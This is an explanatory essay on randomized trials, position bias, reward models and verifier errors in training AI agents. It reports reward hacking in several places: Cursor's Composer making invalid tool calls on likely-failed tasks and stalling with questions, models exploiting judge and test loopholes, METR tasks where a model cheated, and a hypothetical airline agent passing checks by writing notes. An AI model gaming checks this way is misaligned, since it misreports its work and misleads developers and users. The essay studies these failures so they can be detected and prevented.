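Even a perfect record of outcomes doesn't show whether the agent caused them, as with the flight that a storm cancelled. To find out, a developer needs to know what would have happened to the same booking if the agent had acted differently. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, because each booking happens only once. But a developer can estimate the average counterfactual over many bookings, most reliably by choosing the agent's actions at random.

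### What a coin flip estimates

Let Y(1) be the outcome of a task if the agent takes a certain action, and Y(0) the outcome if it does not. The action's effect on that task is Y(1) − Y(0), but a log only ever contains one of the two numbers. Over many tasks,

average effect = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0).

If the agent chooses when to act, the tasks where it acts may differ from the rest, so comparing the two groups mixes the action's effect with any such differences. Deciding by coin flip makes each group a random sample of all the tasks. The mean outcome where the agent acts then estimates the mean of Y(1) for all tasks, and the mean outcome where it doesn't act estimates the mean of Y(0).

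Suppose the agent receives 200 cancellation requests, half of them during a storm warning, and never calls the cancellation tool. It sends some customers a standard confirmation and leaves the others waiting. The airline itself cancels 90% of the flights under a storm warning and none of the rest.

| Who decides which customers get a confirmation | Cancelled with a confirmation | Cancelled without one | Apparent effect |
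|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, which confirms 80 storm requests and 20 others | 72 of 100 | 18 of 100 | +54 points |
| A coin (average result) | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0 |

The confirmation has no effect on any booking, but in the agent's log it appears to add 54 points. Assigning requests by coin flip can also put more storm requests in one group, but such imbalances shrink as the number of requests grows, while the error in the agent's log does not.

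Random assignment gives only an action's average effect. It can't show which bookings the agent caused, and an action that helps half the customers and harms the other half by the same amount will have an average effect of zero.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who use a tool every day can judge its effect without an experiment. The researchers, at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

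Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 136 tasks with permission to use AI and 110 without, most of them in February and March 2025. They mainly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time.

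| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers reported the task times themselves, but screen recordings support their reports. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the reported times and 25% by the recordings. The developers could report how long a task took because they had just done it. They had never done the same task without AI, so their belief in a 20% speed-up was a guess about a counterfactual. They were reasonably good at forecasting which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

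Before any adjustment, the tasks with AI took 34% longer. Judging by the developers' forecasts, the coin had happened to assign slightly harder tasks to AI, so the researchers fitted

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error,

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and the change in time is e^β − 1. This reduced the slowdown to 19%. The adjustment is legitimate because the developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the result of the flip could not have influenced them.

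The size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, which only just excludes zero. The developers' error is easier to establish, since even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% speed-up they thought they had. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust message than "AI slows down developers".

A coding assistant that learned from these developers' impressions would have been rewarded for saving time when it was slowing them down. The developers may have valued something other than speed, though. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

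The coin flip determined only whether developers were allowed to use AI on a task. In the recordings that the researchers labelled, developers used no AI on 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it on 3 of the 54 where it was banned. The 19% is therefore the average effect of allowing AI, which is what a manager deciding whether to allow it would want to know. The developers also knew which condition they were in, and some said that taking part in the study led them to use AI too much.

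An average also describes only the people and tasks in the trial. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an earlier trial in which programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those who could use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were 56% faster, according to Becker and colleagues. Both results can be right, because a short, familiar task is much easier for AI than a change to an old, complicated project that its maintainers know thoroughly.

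### When people avoid the coin

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR estimates that AI cut the time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new ones, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much the benefit has grown.

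The main problem was that more developers now refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made the problem worse.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would cut the time by 5% on six of them and by 60% on the other four, for an average of 27%. If the developer submits only the first six, even a perfectly randomized trial will show an average reduction of 5%, which is correct for those six tasks but understates the reduction across all ten.

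If people abandon the longest tasks in only one group after random assignment, the remaining tasks in the two groups are no longer comparable, even for the people who took part. In this trial, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If the dropped tasks were the longest ones, working without AI would look faster than it is.

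METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) explores how much larger. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI and got an overall speed-up of about 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's data, but warns that the 20% figure is not a best guess.

METR is considering several changes to the design. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to comply, and giving everyone the same tasks would stop them from choosing what to submit. Assigning each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI would also make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but it would put off even more of the people who rely on AI and make effects harder to detect.

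### Clicks on results that few people see

Much of the feedback that products collect comes from logs without random assignment. Search engines are the best-studied case. Users mostly look at the top of a results page, so a good result further down gets few clicks. This is called position bias, and a search engine that ranks results by clicks will tend to keep the same results at the top.

People who run a search often don't see every result. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) corrects for this by estimating what would have happened if everyone had seen every result. Suppose 1,000 people run the same search. All of them see result A, and 100 click it. Only 200 look far enough down to see result B, and 60 of them click it.

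| Result | Seen by | Clicks | Chance of being seen | Weight of each click | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 1.0 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 200 | 60 | 0.2 | 5 | 300 |

Result A has more clicks than result B, but B scores higher when each click counts for 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that a user saw the result. This method is called inverse propensity weighting, and *p* is the propensity. A click that could be recorded only with probability *p* counts for 1/*p* when it is recorded, so it contributes *p* × 1/*p* = 1 on average. The estimate is therefore right on average, regardless of the result's position.

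The method depends on three assumptions:

- Every relevant result has some chance of being seen. No weight can recover clicks on a result that nobody saw.
- The propensity depends only on things the log records. If hurried users both look at fewer results and want different ones, and the log does not record who was in a hurry, the weights will be wrong.
- Position affects whether users see a result, but not whether they click it once they have seen it. Users who trust the top result because it is at the top break this assumption.

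Joachims and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method still finds the best ranking even if users sometimes click irrelevant results. This holds as long as users click the relevant results they see more often than the irrelevant ones, and both click rates are the same at every position.

The propensities usually have to come from an experiment, because a log records which results were on the page but not which ones the user looked at. For some searches, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result with one at a random position. If the same document gets 100 clicks per 1,000 searches at the top and 20 at position ten, users are a fifth as likely to look at position ten as at the top. They used a week of these swaps to calculate weights for data they had collected without randomisation.

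Weighting makes the estimate noisier. In the example, the estimate of 300 clicks for B has a standard error of about 38, compared with about 14 if everyone had seen B. If only 1% of users saw B, there would be about three clicks, each with a weight of 100. The estimate would still average 300, but its standard error would be about 173, so a few chance clicks could change the ranking.

A common remedy, called clipping, treats very small propensities as if they were larger. With a minimum of 0.05, each of those three clicks would count for 20 instead of 100. The standard error would fall to about 35, but the estimate would average only 60, and B would drop below A again. Clipping reduces the noise but brings back some of the position bias.

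In simulations based on rated search results from Yahoo, a learner that ignored position bias hardly improved with more data. The weighted learner approached the performance of one trained on complete, error-free ratings, although without clipping it did worse than the unweighted learner when data was scarce. Joachims and colleagues then tried the method on a live search engine for scientific articles, using 21 days of clicks. They compared two rankings by mixing them into one list and checking which ranking's results users clicked more. The weighted ranking beat the unweighted one in 95 searches, lost in 60 and tied in 102.

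Without swaps, propensities are hard to estimate. Search engines deliberately put relevant results near the top, so relevance confounds the estimates by affecting both position and clicks. *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (2023) proposes a way to adjust for this. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) reports that in logs from a real search engine, the estimated chance of being seen was not even lower for lower-ranked results. The researchers suspect that invalid clicks, deliberate attacks and differences in how results appear on the page distorted the estimates. They instead used fixed weights based on how the share of clicks changes with position.

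An airline could apply the same method to its agent. If the agent sometimes chooses at random between two ways of handling a request and records the probability of each, a developer can later estimate how well a different mix of the two would have worked. But if the agent has zero probability of calling the cancellation tool during a storm warning, the log will contain no evidence of what the tool would have done then, and weighting the logged cases can't make up for that.

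### Failures that never reached the reward

A more damaging gap arises when a system controls which of its own attempts receive feedback. Jackson and colleagues describe two such cases at Cursor, which trains its Composer model on users' responses in five-hour cycles. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.

Cursor judges Composer by what users do, such as whether they keep its code edits or send a dissatisfied follow-up. The company reports that in A/B tests on Composer 1.5, edits persisted 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. It gives no sample sizes or error margins, and nobody outside the company has checked the results.

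To read a file or run a command, Composer has to call a tool in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward.

An example with invented numbers shows why this worked. Suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a certain kind of task. An honest attempt then averages −0.6, while a broken call scores 0. Training makes honest attempts less likely but doesn't discourage broken calls, so broken calls become a growing share of the model's actions.

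Discarding broken calls also distorts any success rate calculated from the remaining data. If Composer completes 20 of 100 tasks and emits broken calls on 60 of the 80 it would otherwise fail, the data contains 40 attempts with 20 successes. The success rate appears to be 50%, although Composer completed only 20% of users' tasks. Weighting would not fix this, because the discarded failures had no chance of being counted. Cursor fixed it by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples.

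In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward would eventually make another question worse than an edit. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

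Nie and colleagues found the opposite problem at Meta, where users' ratings undervalued useful questions. A question is worth asking if the user ends up with a better result than they would have had if the model had gone ahead immediately, and neither reward made that comparison. A developer could estimate the difference by randomly choosing between asking and editing in borderline cases, then scoring the finished task in both groups.

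Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because real users want their work done and will complain if it isn't. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must make the model better. But in both their examples, the reward did not capture what users wanted. The company found and fixed these two problems, but its account cannot show how many others it missed.

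### Changing one quality of a response

Comparisons between responses raise a similar attribution problem. When people prefer a response that is both accurate and long, a reward model cannot tell from that choice which quality they liked. The ideal evidence would be the same response with only its length changed. If T(z) is a response whose length is z, a reward model that ignores length must satisfy

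r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for any two lengths z and z′.

This condition is called counterfactual invariance. Wang and colleagues, who used the artificial data in which "Yes, you are right." usually marked the preferred answer, point out that such pairs are hard to make. Cutting a response from 100 words to 50 almost always changes its content too. They therefore enforce a weaker condition, which is that the scores should have the same distribution at every length. They sort the responses into groups by length and train the reward model on

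loss = errors in predicting preferences + λ × differences in scores between the groups,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One version of the penalty compares all responses. Another compares preferred responses only with other preferred ones, and rejected responses only with other rejected ones.

After training with an ordinary reward model, a chatbot included the phrase "Yes, you are right." in all 50 of its sampled answers on 92.7% of test questions. The first version of the penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the second to 19.8%. However, the question template had the user suggest the correct answer, so agreeing would have been right. The test shows that the penalty reduces the use of a stock phrase, but not that it makes the chatbot better at correcting people who are wrong.

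The penalty can also remove useful information. In a test on film reviews, the second version of the penalty lowered the average accuracy on reviews that mentioned a chosen theme, such as music, from 74% to 58%, while the first raised it to 88%. On restaurant reviews, both versions raised it above 97%. A reward model that ignores length must give the same spread of scores at every length, but a model could meet that condition and still favour long answers to some questions and short answers to others.

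In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to make approximate counterfactual pairs. The language model lists the qualities that should matter for a request, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites a response to make it better or worse on one of these qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the airline, it might change only the refund amount in a message, from the correct $240 to $420.

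Rewriting often changes other things as well, since a clearer answer may also be longer. The researchers therefore attach the same two responses to an unrelated question, such as how to bake bread, and label the pair a tie. Neither refund message answers that question, so any difference between their scores must come from something irrelevant. If Δ is the difference and σ turns it into a probability, the loss for a tie is

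−½ × [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

It is smallest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and it rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2.

This method raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model from 81.2% to 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. An earlier method that also adds artificial pairs reached 82.5%. Most of the gain over that method came from safety and reasoning questions. With a different kind of reward model, the new method did worse than the earlier one on difficult chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%). Training on both ties and rewritten pairs made the reward model more robust than training on rewritten pairs alone.

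Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming any qualities in advance. Their model splits its internal description of a response into causal and non-causal parts and calculates the reward only from the causal part. A second predictor estimates people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training alters that part until the predictor fails. The researchers report better accuracy on mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and flattery.

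| Method | What someone must specify | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Independence penalty (Wang and colleagues) | The irrelevant factor, such as length | Stock phrase in every sampled answer on 19.8% of questions, down from 92.7% |
| Rewritten pairs and ties (Srivastava and colleagues) | The qualities that matter, which a language model lists | RewardBench accuracy of 87.8%, up from 81.2% |
| Split representation (Yang and colleagues) | Neither | Better accuracy, less sensitivity to length and flattery |

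The researchers used different tests, so these results can't rank the methods. Yang and colleagues' method doesn't require specifying anything, but it treats information as causal if it helps predict people's choices. If raters consistently reward flattery, flattery predicts their choices, so the training objective favors keeping it in the causal part. The method is therefore better suited to removing features that have little to do with preferences than features that people prefer for bad reasons.

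Srivastava and colleagues' method relies on the language model's list of what makes an answer good. If that list includes a reassuring tone, the rewritten pairs will train the reward model to score reassuring answers higher. Their mathematical guarantee also assumes that each rewrite changes one quality and leaves the others exactly as they were.

None of the three methods can determine whether an approved response succeeded, because preference data does not contain that information. For example, two airlines' agents might send identical cancellation confirmations when only one of them actually cancels the bookings. Neither airline's raters can see the database, so they make the same choices, and any method that uses only those choices must give both agents the same reward.

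### A fair comparison of the wrong thing

Random assignment removes confounding, so a developer can trust that the agent's action caused the difference between the groups. But the test only shows a difference in whatever the developer measured. In OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update, that was how much users liked the update.

The trial by Becker and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure matters. Relative to the forecast length of their tasks, developers wrote 47% more code when they could use AI, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). They also took 19% longer to finish with AI. An equally well randomised study that counted lines of code would have suggested that AI made the developers more productive.

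An airline could likewise randomly assign customers to the agent that always claims success or to the candid one, which completes more cancellations but is thanked less often. If the airline judged the agents by how often customers thanked them, adding more customers would only make it more confident in choosing the worse agent. It would instead have to check the booking records to compare how many cancellations each agent completed.

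## Automatic checks and their errors

If an airline's agent learns from thousands of conversations a day, staff cannot look up the booking after every cancellation request. Developers therefore use verifiers, which accept or reject attempts automatically. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of the errors verifiers make and how those errors affect training. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers can compare a verifier's decisions with the results of a slower, more careful check.

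### What each check examines

An answer checker, which compares a response's final answer with a key, mostly errs by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 12/36 when the key has 1/3. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematical answers these checkers accept are correct. But the checkers accept only 86–93% of correct answers on average, and only 35–58% on general science questions. Small differences in settings greatly change the acceptance rate. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key.

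The answer key can also be wrong, and an answer checker ignores the reasoning, so it accepts correct answers that come from bad reasoning. *Cliff* (2026) compares a checker's verdicts with those of a teacher model that also judged the reasoning. The two agreed on 85–90% of responses, but the checker accepted some that the teacher rejected. The teacher makes mistakes too, so not all of these responses were flawed.

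A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs, so it misses any mistake that appears only on other inputs. Tests therefore mostly err by accepting wrong programs. When researchers wrote 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. The original tests for MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger suite rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger suite had rejected some correct programs.

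Missed mistakes also limit the common practice of generating programs until one passes. If 10% of a model's programs are correct and the tests accept 5% of the wrong ones, only 69% of the programs that pass are correct. Making more attempts raises the chance that some program passes, but a program that passes is still only 69% likely to be correct.

A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. If someone mistranslates a problem into a claim about all whole numbers that are both above 5 and below 3, the claim is easy to prove because no such numbers exist. An audit of five collections of formal problems reported 4,833 findings, including empty statements like this and others that nobody could prove. The auditors proved 398 of the findings mechanically.

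A judging model reads a response and gives a verdict, sometimes using an answer key or a list of criteria. It can recognise that 12/36 equals 1/3, but it may accept a persuasive wrong answer. The table compares three verifiers from the survey. J is the share of a true difference that remains in the signal.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
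| Judging model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on other test sets | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The third row shows that a model used as a verifier can also be too strict. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what a verifier checks and who built it. Even a fixed program can accept answers it should reject if it checks the wrong thing. In one set of logic puzzles, models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether they labelled the given examples correctly. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one trained model listed the labels without finding a rule.

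Judging models are especially vulnerable to deliberate attack. When researchers in one study submitted short texts that contained no answer, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and GPT-o1 6.0%. Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Another study estimated that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two independent votes, because their mistakes overlap.

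### Training with random errors

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a randomly chosen share of them, so that every correct answer received 0 and every wrong answer received 1. With 40% of the problems reversed, the model still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were accurate. Training failed when 50% were reversed.

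Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain how a model can learn from so many wrong rewards. Reversing all the rewards for a question turns each response's advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

(1 − *p*) × A − *p* × A = (1 − 2*p*) × A.

At 40%, a fifth of the signal remains, still in the right direction, and at 50% none remains. The formula describes the average update before clipping, so it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn.

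Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to zero when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although under the formula two fifths of the signal should have survived. They attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise reports that models tolerate bad rewards on tasks they are already good at and gain little from such rewards on other tasks. In a harsher test, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost the whole key was wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they had learned the wrong answers.

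The 72% is also less impressive than it looks. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers. Its score still reached 70.2%, then fell as its responses grew too long to finish. Most of the rise from 5% therefore didn't require the reward to identify correct answers. Wu and colleagues also found that a related Qwen model could recite parts of MATH-500, the test used here, so high scores on it may not reflect new ability.

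### Training with errors the model can exploit

Egashira and colleagues planted exploitable errors in a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In one experiment, the verifier accepted every correct answer, but also any response that contained a certain keyword. Training with an accurate verifier raised accuracy from about 20% to 85.6%. With the flawed verifier, accuracy ended at 0.6% when the keyword was one associated with computer code, and at 64.3% when it was a polite opening word.

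Rewarding a keyword also changed the rest of the models' responses. With the first keyword, the model wrote code that it could not run, then gave an arbitrary number as the result. The polite word appeared at the start of mostly correct working, so rewarding it did less harm.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They calculate each response's advantage using the true result, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger:

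C = mean true advantage of the responses with the trigger.

With two correct responses in a group of eight, the advantages are again about +1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong response. If the trigger appears in both correct responses and one wrong one, C is +0.96. If it appears in three wrong responses and no correct ones, C is −0.58.

They repeated the experiment with many three-word triggers. Common triggers with a negative C led to collapse, because the reward strengthened habits that produced wrong answers. Common triggers with a positive C usually led to a plateau, because the model soon earned the full reward on nearly every response and had no differences in reward left to learn from. Rare triggers with a negative C tended to die out before they did any damage.

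Wrongly rejecting correct answers did far less harm. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual, so this verifier did less damage than one with a single bad keyword.

The same thing can happen without a planted error. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that produced the same stock text in 94% of its outputs after being trained against a vulnerable judge. In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed after the model found something the judge would wrongly accept.

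But models do not always learn to exploit systematic errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, weak tests from MBPP passed wrong programs that used no trick. This inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. Over 800 training steps, the model did not learn to produce more wrong programs that passed.

### Error rates that change during training

Developers usually measure a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of responses before training begins. That measurement can go out of date quickly. In one of the arithmetic experiments, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to correct. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers, because the model had learned to write ones that were close to correct.

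Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe mathematically how this can happen. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Let *p* be the share of all responses that it accepts and *q* the share of those that are actually wrong. The share of all responses that are correct is then

*p* × (1 − *q*).

If *p* rises from 50% to 90% while *q* rises from 20% to 60%, the reward rises by 40 points, but the share of correct responses falls from 40% to 36%. In general, correctness falls while the reward rises whenever

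*p* × (rate of change of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of change of *p*).

The left side is what the model loses as accepted errors replace correct responses, and the right side is what it gains as the verifier accepts more responses overall.

Two effects determine whether *q* grows. The model is rewarded for the accepted errors it already produces, so it produces more of them. Training also moves the model away from rejected responses, which may favour accepted errors over correct responses, or the reverse. If this favours correct responses strongly enough, *q* can fall. Moya and colleagues prove that the developer can't tell which of these is happening from the training record alone, and so needs other information about the true results.

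Verifiers can also become less accurate as a model improves, because a better model's mistakes are harder to detect. In one study in the survey, a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Nobody trained a model against that verifier, so the drop did not come from reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the verifier's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

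### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier errs, the training method can allow for those errors. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. Let *f* be the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers it rejects. The backward correction subtracts *f* from each reward and divides the result by J, which is 1 − *f* − *m*, so it requires both rates. The same calculation recovers the true completion rate from customers' thanks.

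The forward correction needs only *m*. Each accepted response gets a weight of *m*, and each rejected response gets a weight of *m* − 1. For the airline's database check, which misses 10% of successes and accepts 2% of failures, the weights are +0.1 and −0.9. The average weights are then

completed cancellation: 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0,

failed cancellation: 0.02 × 0.1 − 0.98 × 0.9 = −0.88.

On average, training leaves completed cancellations alone and makes failures less likely. Since probabilities must add up to 1, this moves the policy in the same direction as an accurate reward would, but more slowly.

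Cai and colleagues estimate *m* during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small judging model. If they send 10% and the judge overturns 30 rejections, they estimate that the checker rejected 300 correct answers. The estimate relies on the judge being right about those 30.

Both corrections also require skipping the usual calculation of advantages, which subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. The backward correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so this calculation would cancel it exactly.

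How much the corrections help depends heavily on the kind of error. When the verifier wrongly rejected certain answer formats, the forward correction raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2. With naturally occurring errors, the two corrections added only 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary answer checker.

Both methods assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, which is false if the key is wrong for some questions. The verifier then rejects every correct answer to those questions but accepts correct answers to the others, so an average error rate describes neither group. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own wrong ones and found that the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. The only remedy that worked was rechecking the answers in the key.

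Nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable error, but the airline's loophole shows the problem. If the agent gets a failed cancellation accepted by writing a note in the booking, the backward correction slightly raises the reward, to (1 − 0.02) / 0.88, or about 1.11 points. The forward correction also gives the failed cancellation a positive weight. Neither method can identify the failures that used the loophole.

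### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

The optimistic view is that an imperfect verifier is often good enough to train a model well. Plesner and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on MBPP and reversing all the test results for a random share of questions. With up to 20% of questions reversed, the model's score late in training stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 it reached with accurate rewards. It lost about 2 points at 30% and did substantially worse at 40% or more.

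The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, as its authors acknowledge. They used only 90 test problems, so each problem counts for more than one percentage point. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The errors were also redrawn each time the model saw a question, so errors on different attempts could cancel out, which would not happen with a real verifier that makes the same mistake every time.

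How the errors are grouped also matters. In the table, each kind of error had a 10% chance of occurring.

| Results reversed | Final score |
|---|---|
| None | 88.4 |
| Every test of every program for a question | 88.3 |
| One test, for every program | 88.1 |
| Every test of one program | 86.3 |
| One test of one program | 85.2 |

When results are reversed for a whole question at a time, the ranking of the model's programs on each question is either correct or fully reversed, and more rankings are correct than reversed. Reversing a single program's results can scramble the ranking in ways that cancel out less completely. The last three rows come from only two training runs each, so the differences are uncertain.

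Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with judging models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 87.1, compared with 90.0 for accurate tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 and fell to 65.2 while the scores given by the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of the correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Even the weaker result was better than the untrained model's 48.7, so a poor verifier may still be worth using if the developer stops training in time. Each judge was used in only one training run.

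Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier is good enough. Qwen2.5-7B learned even when 40% of the rewards were reversed, which is equivalent to using a verifier with 60% accuracy. In another study that Gupta and Joshi report, judges with up to 81% accuracy left a model worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. Even when two verifiers have the same J, the errors of one may harm training more than those of the other. In programming experiments by Rad and colleagues, training with a verifier with a J of 0.3 produced a score of 16.0 if the verifier mostly rejected correct programs and 14.6 if it mostly accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8 with accurate tests.

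The evidence supports using an imperfect verifier when its errors are close to random and the model is already fairly good at the task. The developer also needs a separate, trusted test to notice if the reward diverges from the true results.

### Flawed tests in published scores

Developers also use verifiers to compare finished models, and the same errors can then distort published results. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real software bugs, and each fix is run against tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which, for 28.5% of the sampled problems, an automated attacker found a fix that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

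OpenAI audited two such benchmarks in 2026, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. For SWE-bench Verified, it examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole set). Because OpenAI chose problems that models failed, its audit was suited to finding tests that were too strict. The automated attacker looked for tests that were too lenient, and SWE-bench Verified had both faults. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

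Cheating can distort a score even more. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR does not consider these figures robust, and it had already warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The automatic scoring could not settle which figure was closer to the truth, because the disputed attempts had passed it.

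## Audits and trials before feedback is learned

Rerunning a verifier can't reveal the errors it has accepted. Collecting more training data doesn't help either, because the verifier applies the same rule to new attempts. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing possible worlds that differ only in which accepted answers are correct.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose again that the airline's database check accepts any booking with "cancelled" in its notes field. The agent completes some cancellations with the proper tool, but for others it only writes the note. There are two possibilities:

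- In world A, airline staff read the notes each night and cancel those bookings, so every accepted attempt is a success.
- In world B, nobody reads the notes, so every attempt with only a note is an accepted error.

With the same starting model and the same random choices, the agent handles the first request identically in both worlds, the check gives the same reward, and training makes the same update. The same is then true of every later request, so even after a million requests the two training records match in every response, reward and weight.

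A monitor that uses only this record must raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither. If it raises one, the alarm is false in world A, and if it doesn't, it misses the errors in world B. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the chance of an alarm is still the same in both worlds.

Even if the developer learns that some accepted attempts are wrong, they still can't tell from the record which ones. In world C, staff act on the notes, but the cancellation tool works on a test copy of the database and cancels nothing real. The record is again the same. A monitor that labels the note-only attempts as errors is right in world B and wrong in world C. For any accepted attempt, the monitor's chances of being wrong in these two worlds add up to 1, so in at least one of them the chance is 1/2 or more.

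The same swap shows that no repair is guaranteed to work, because a training change that makes note-only attempts rarer removes errors in world B but successes in world C.

Keeping the trained model close to the original, a common precaution, doesn't remove this limit. If K is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's responses have moved from the original's, the share of responses that are accepted errors can change by at most √(K/2). With K = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points, so a model that started with 39% accepted errors would end somewhere between 29% and 49%. The precaution doesn't make a decrease more likely than an increase.

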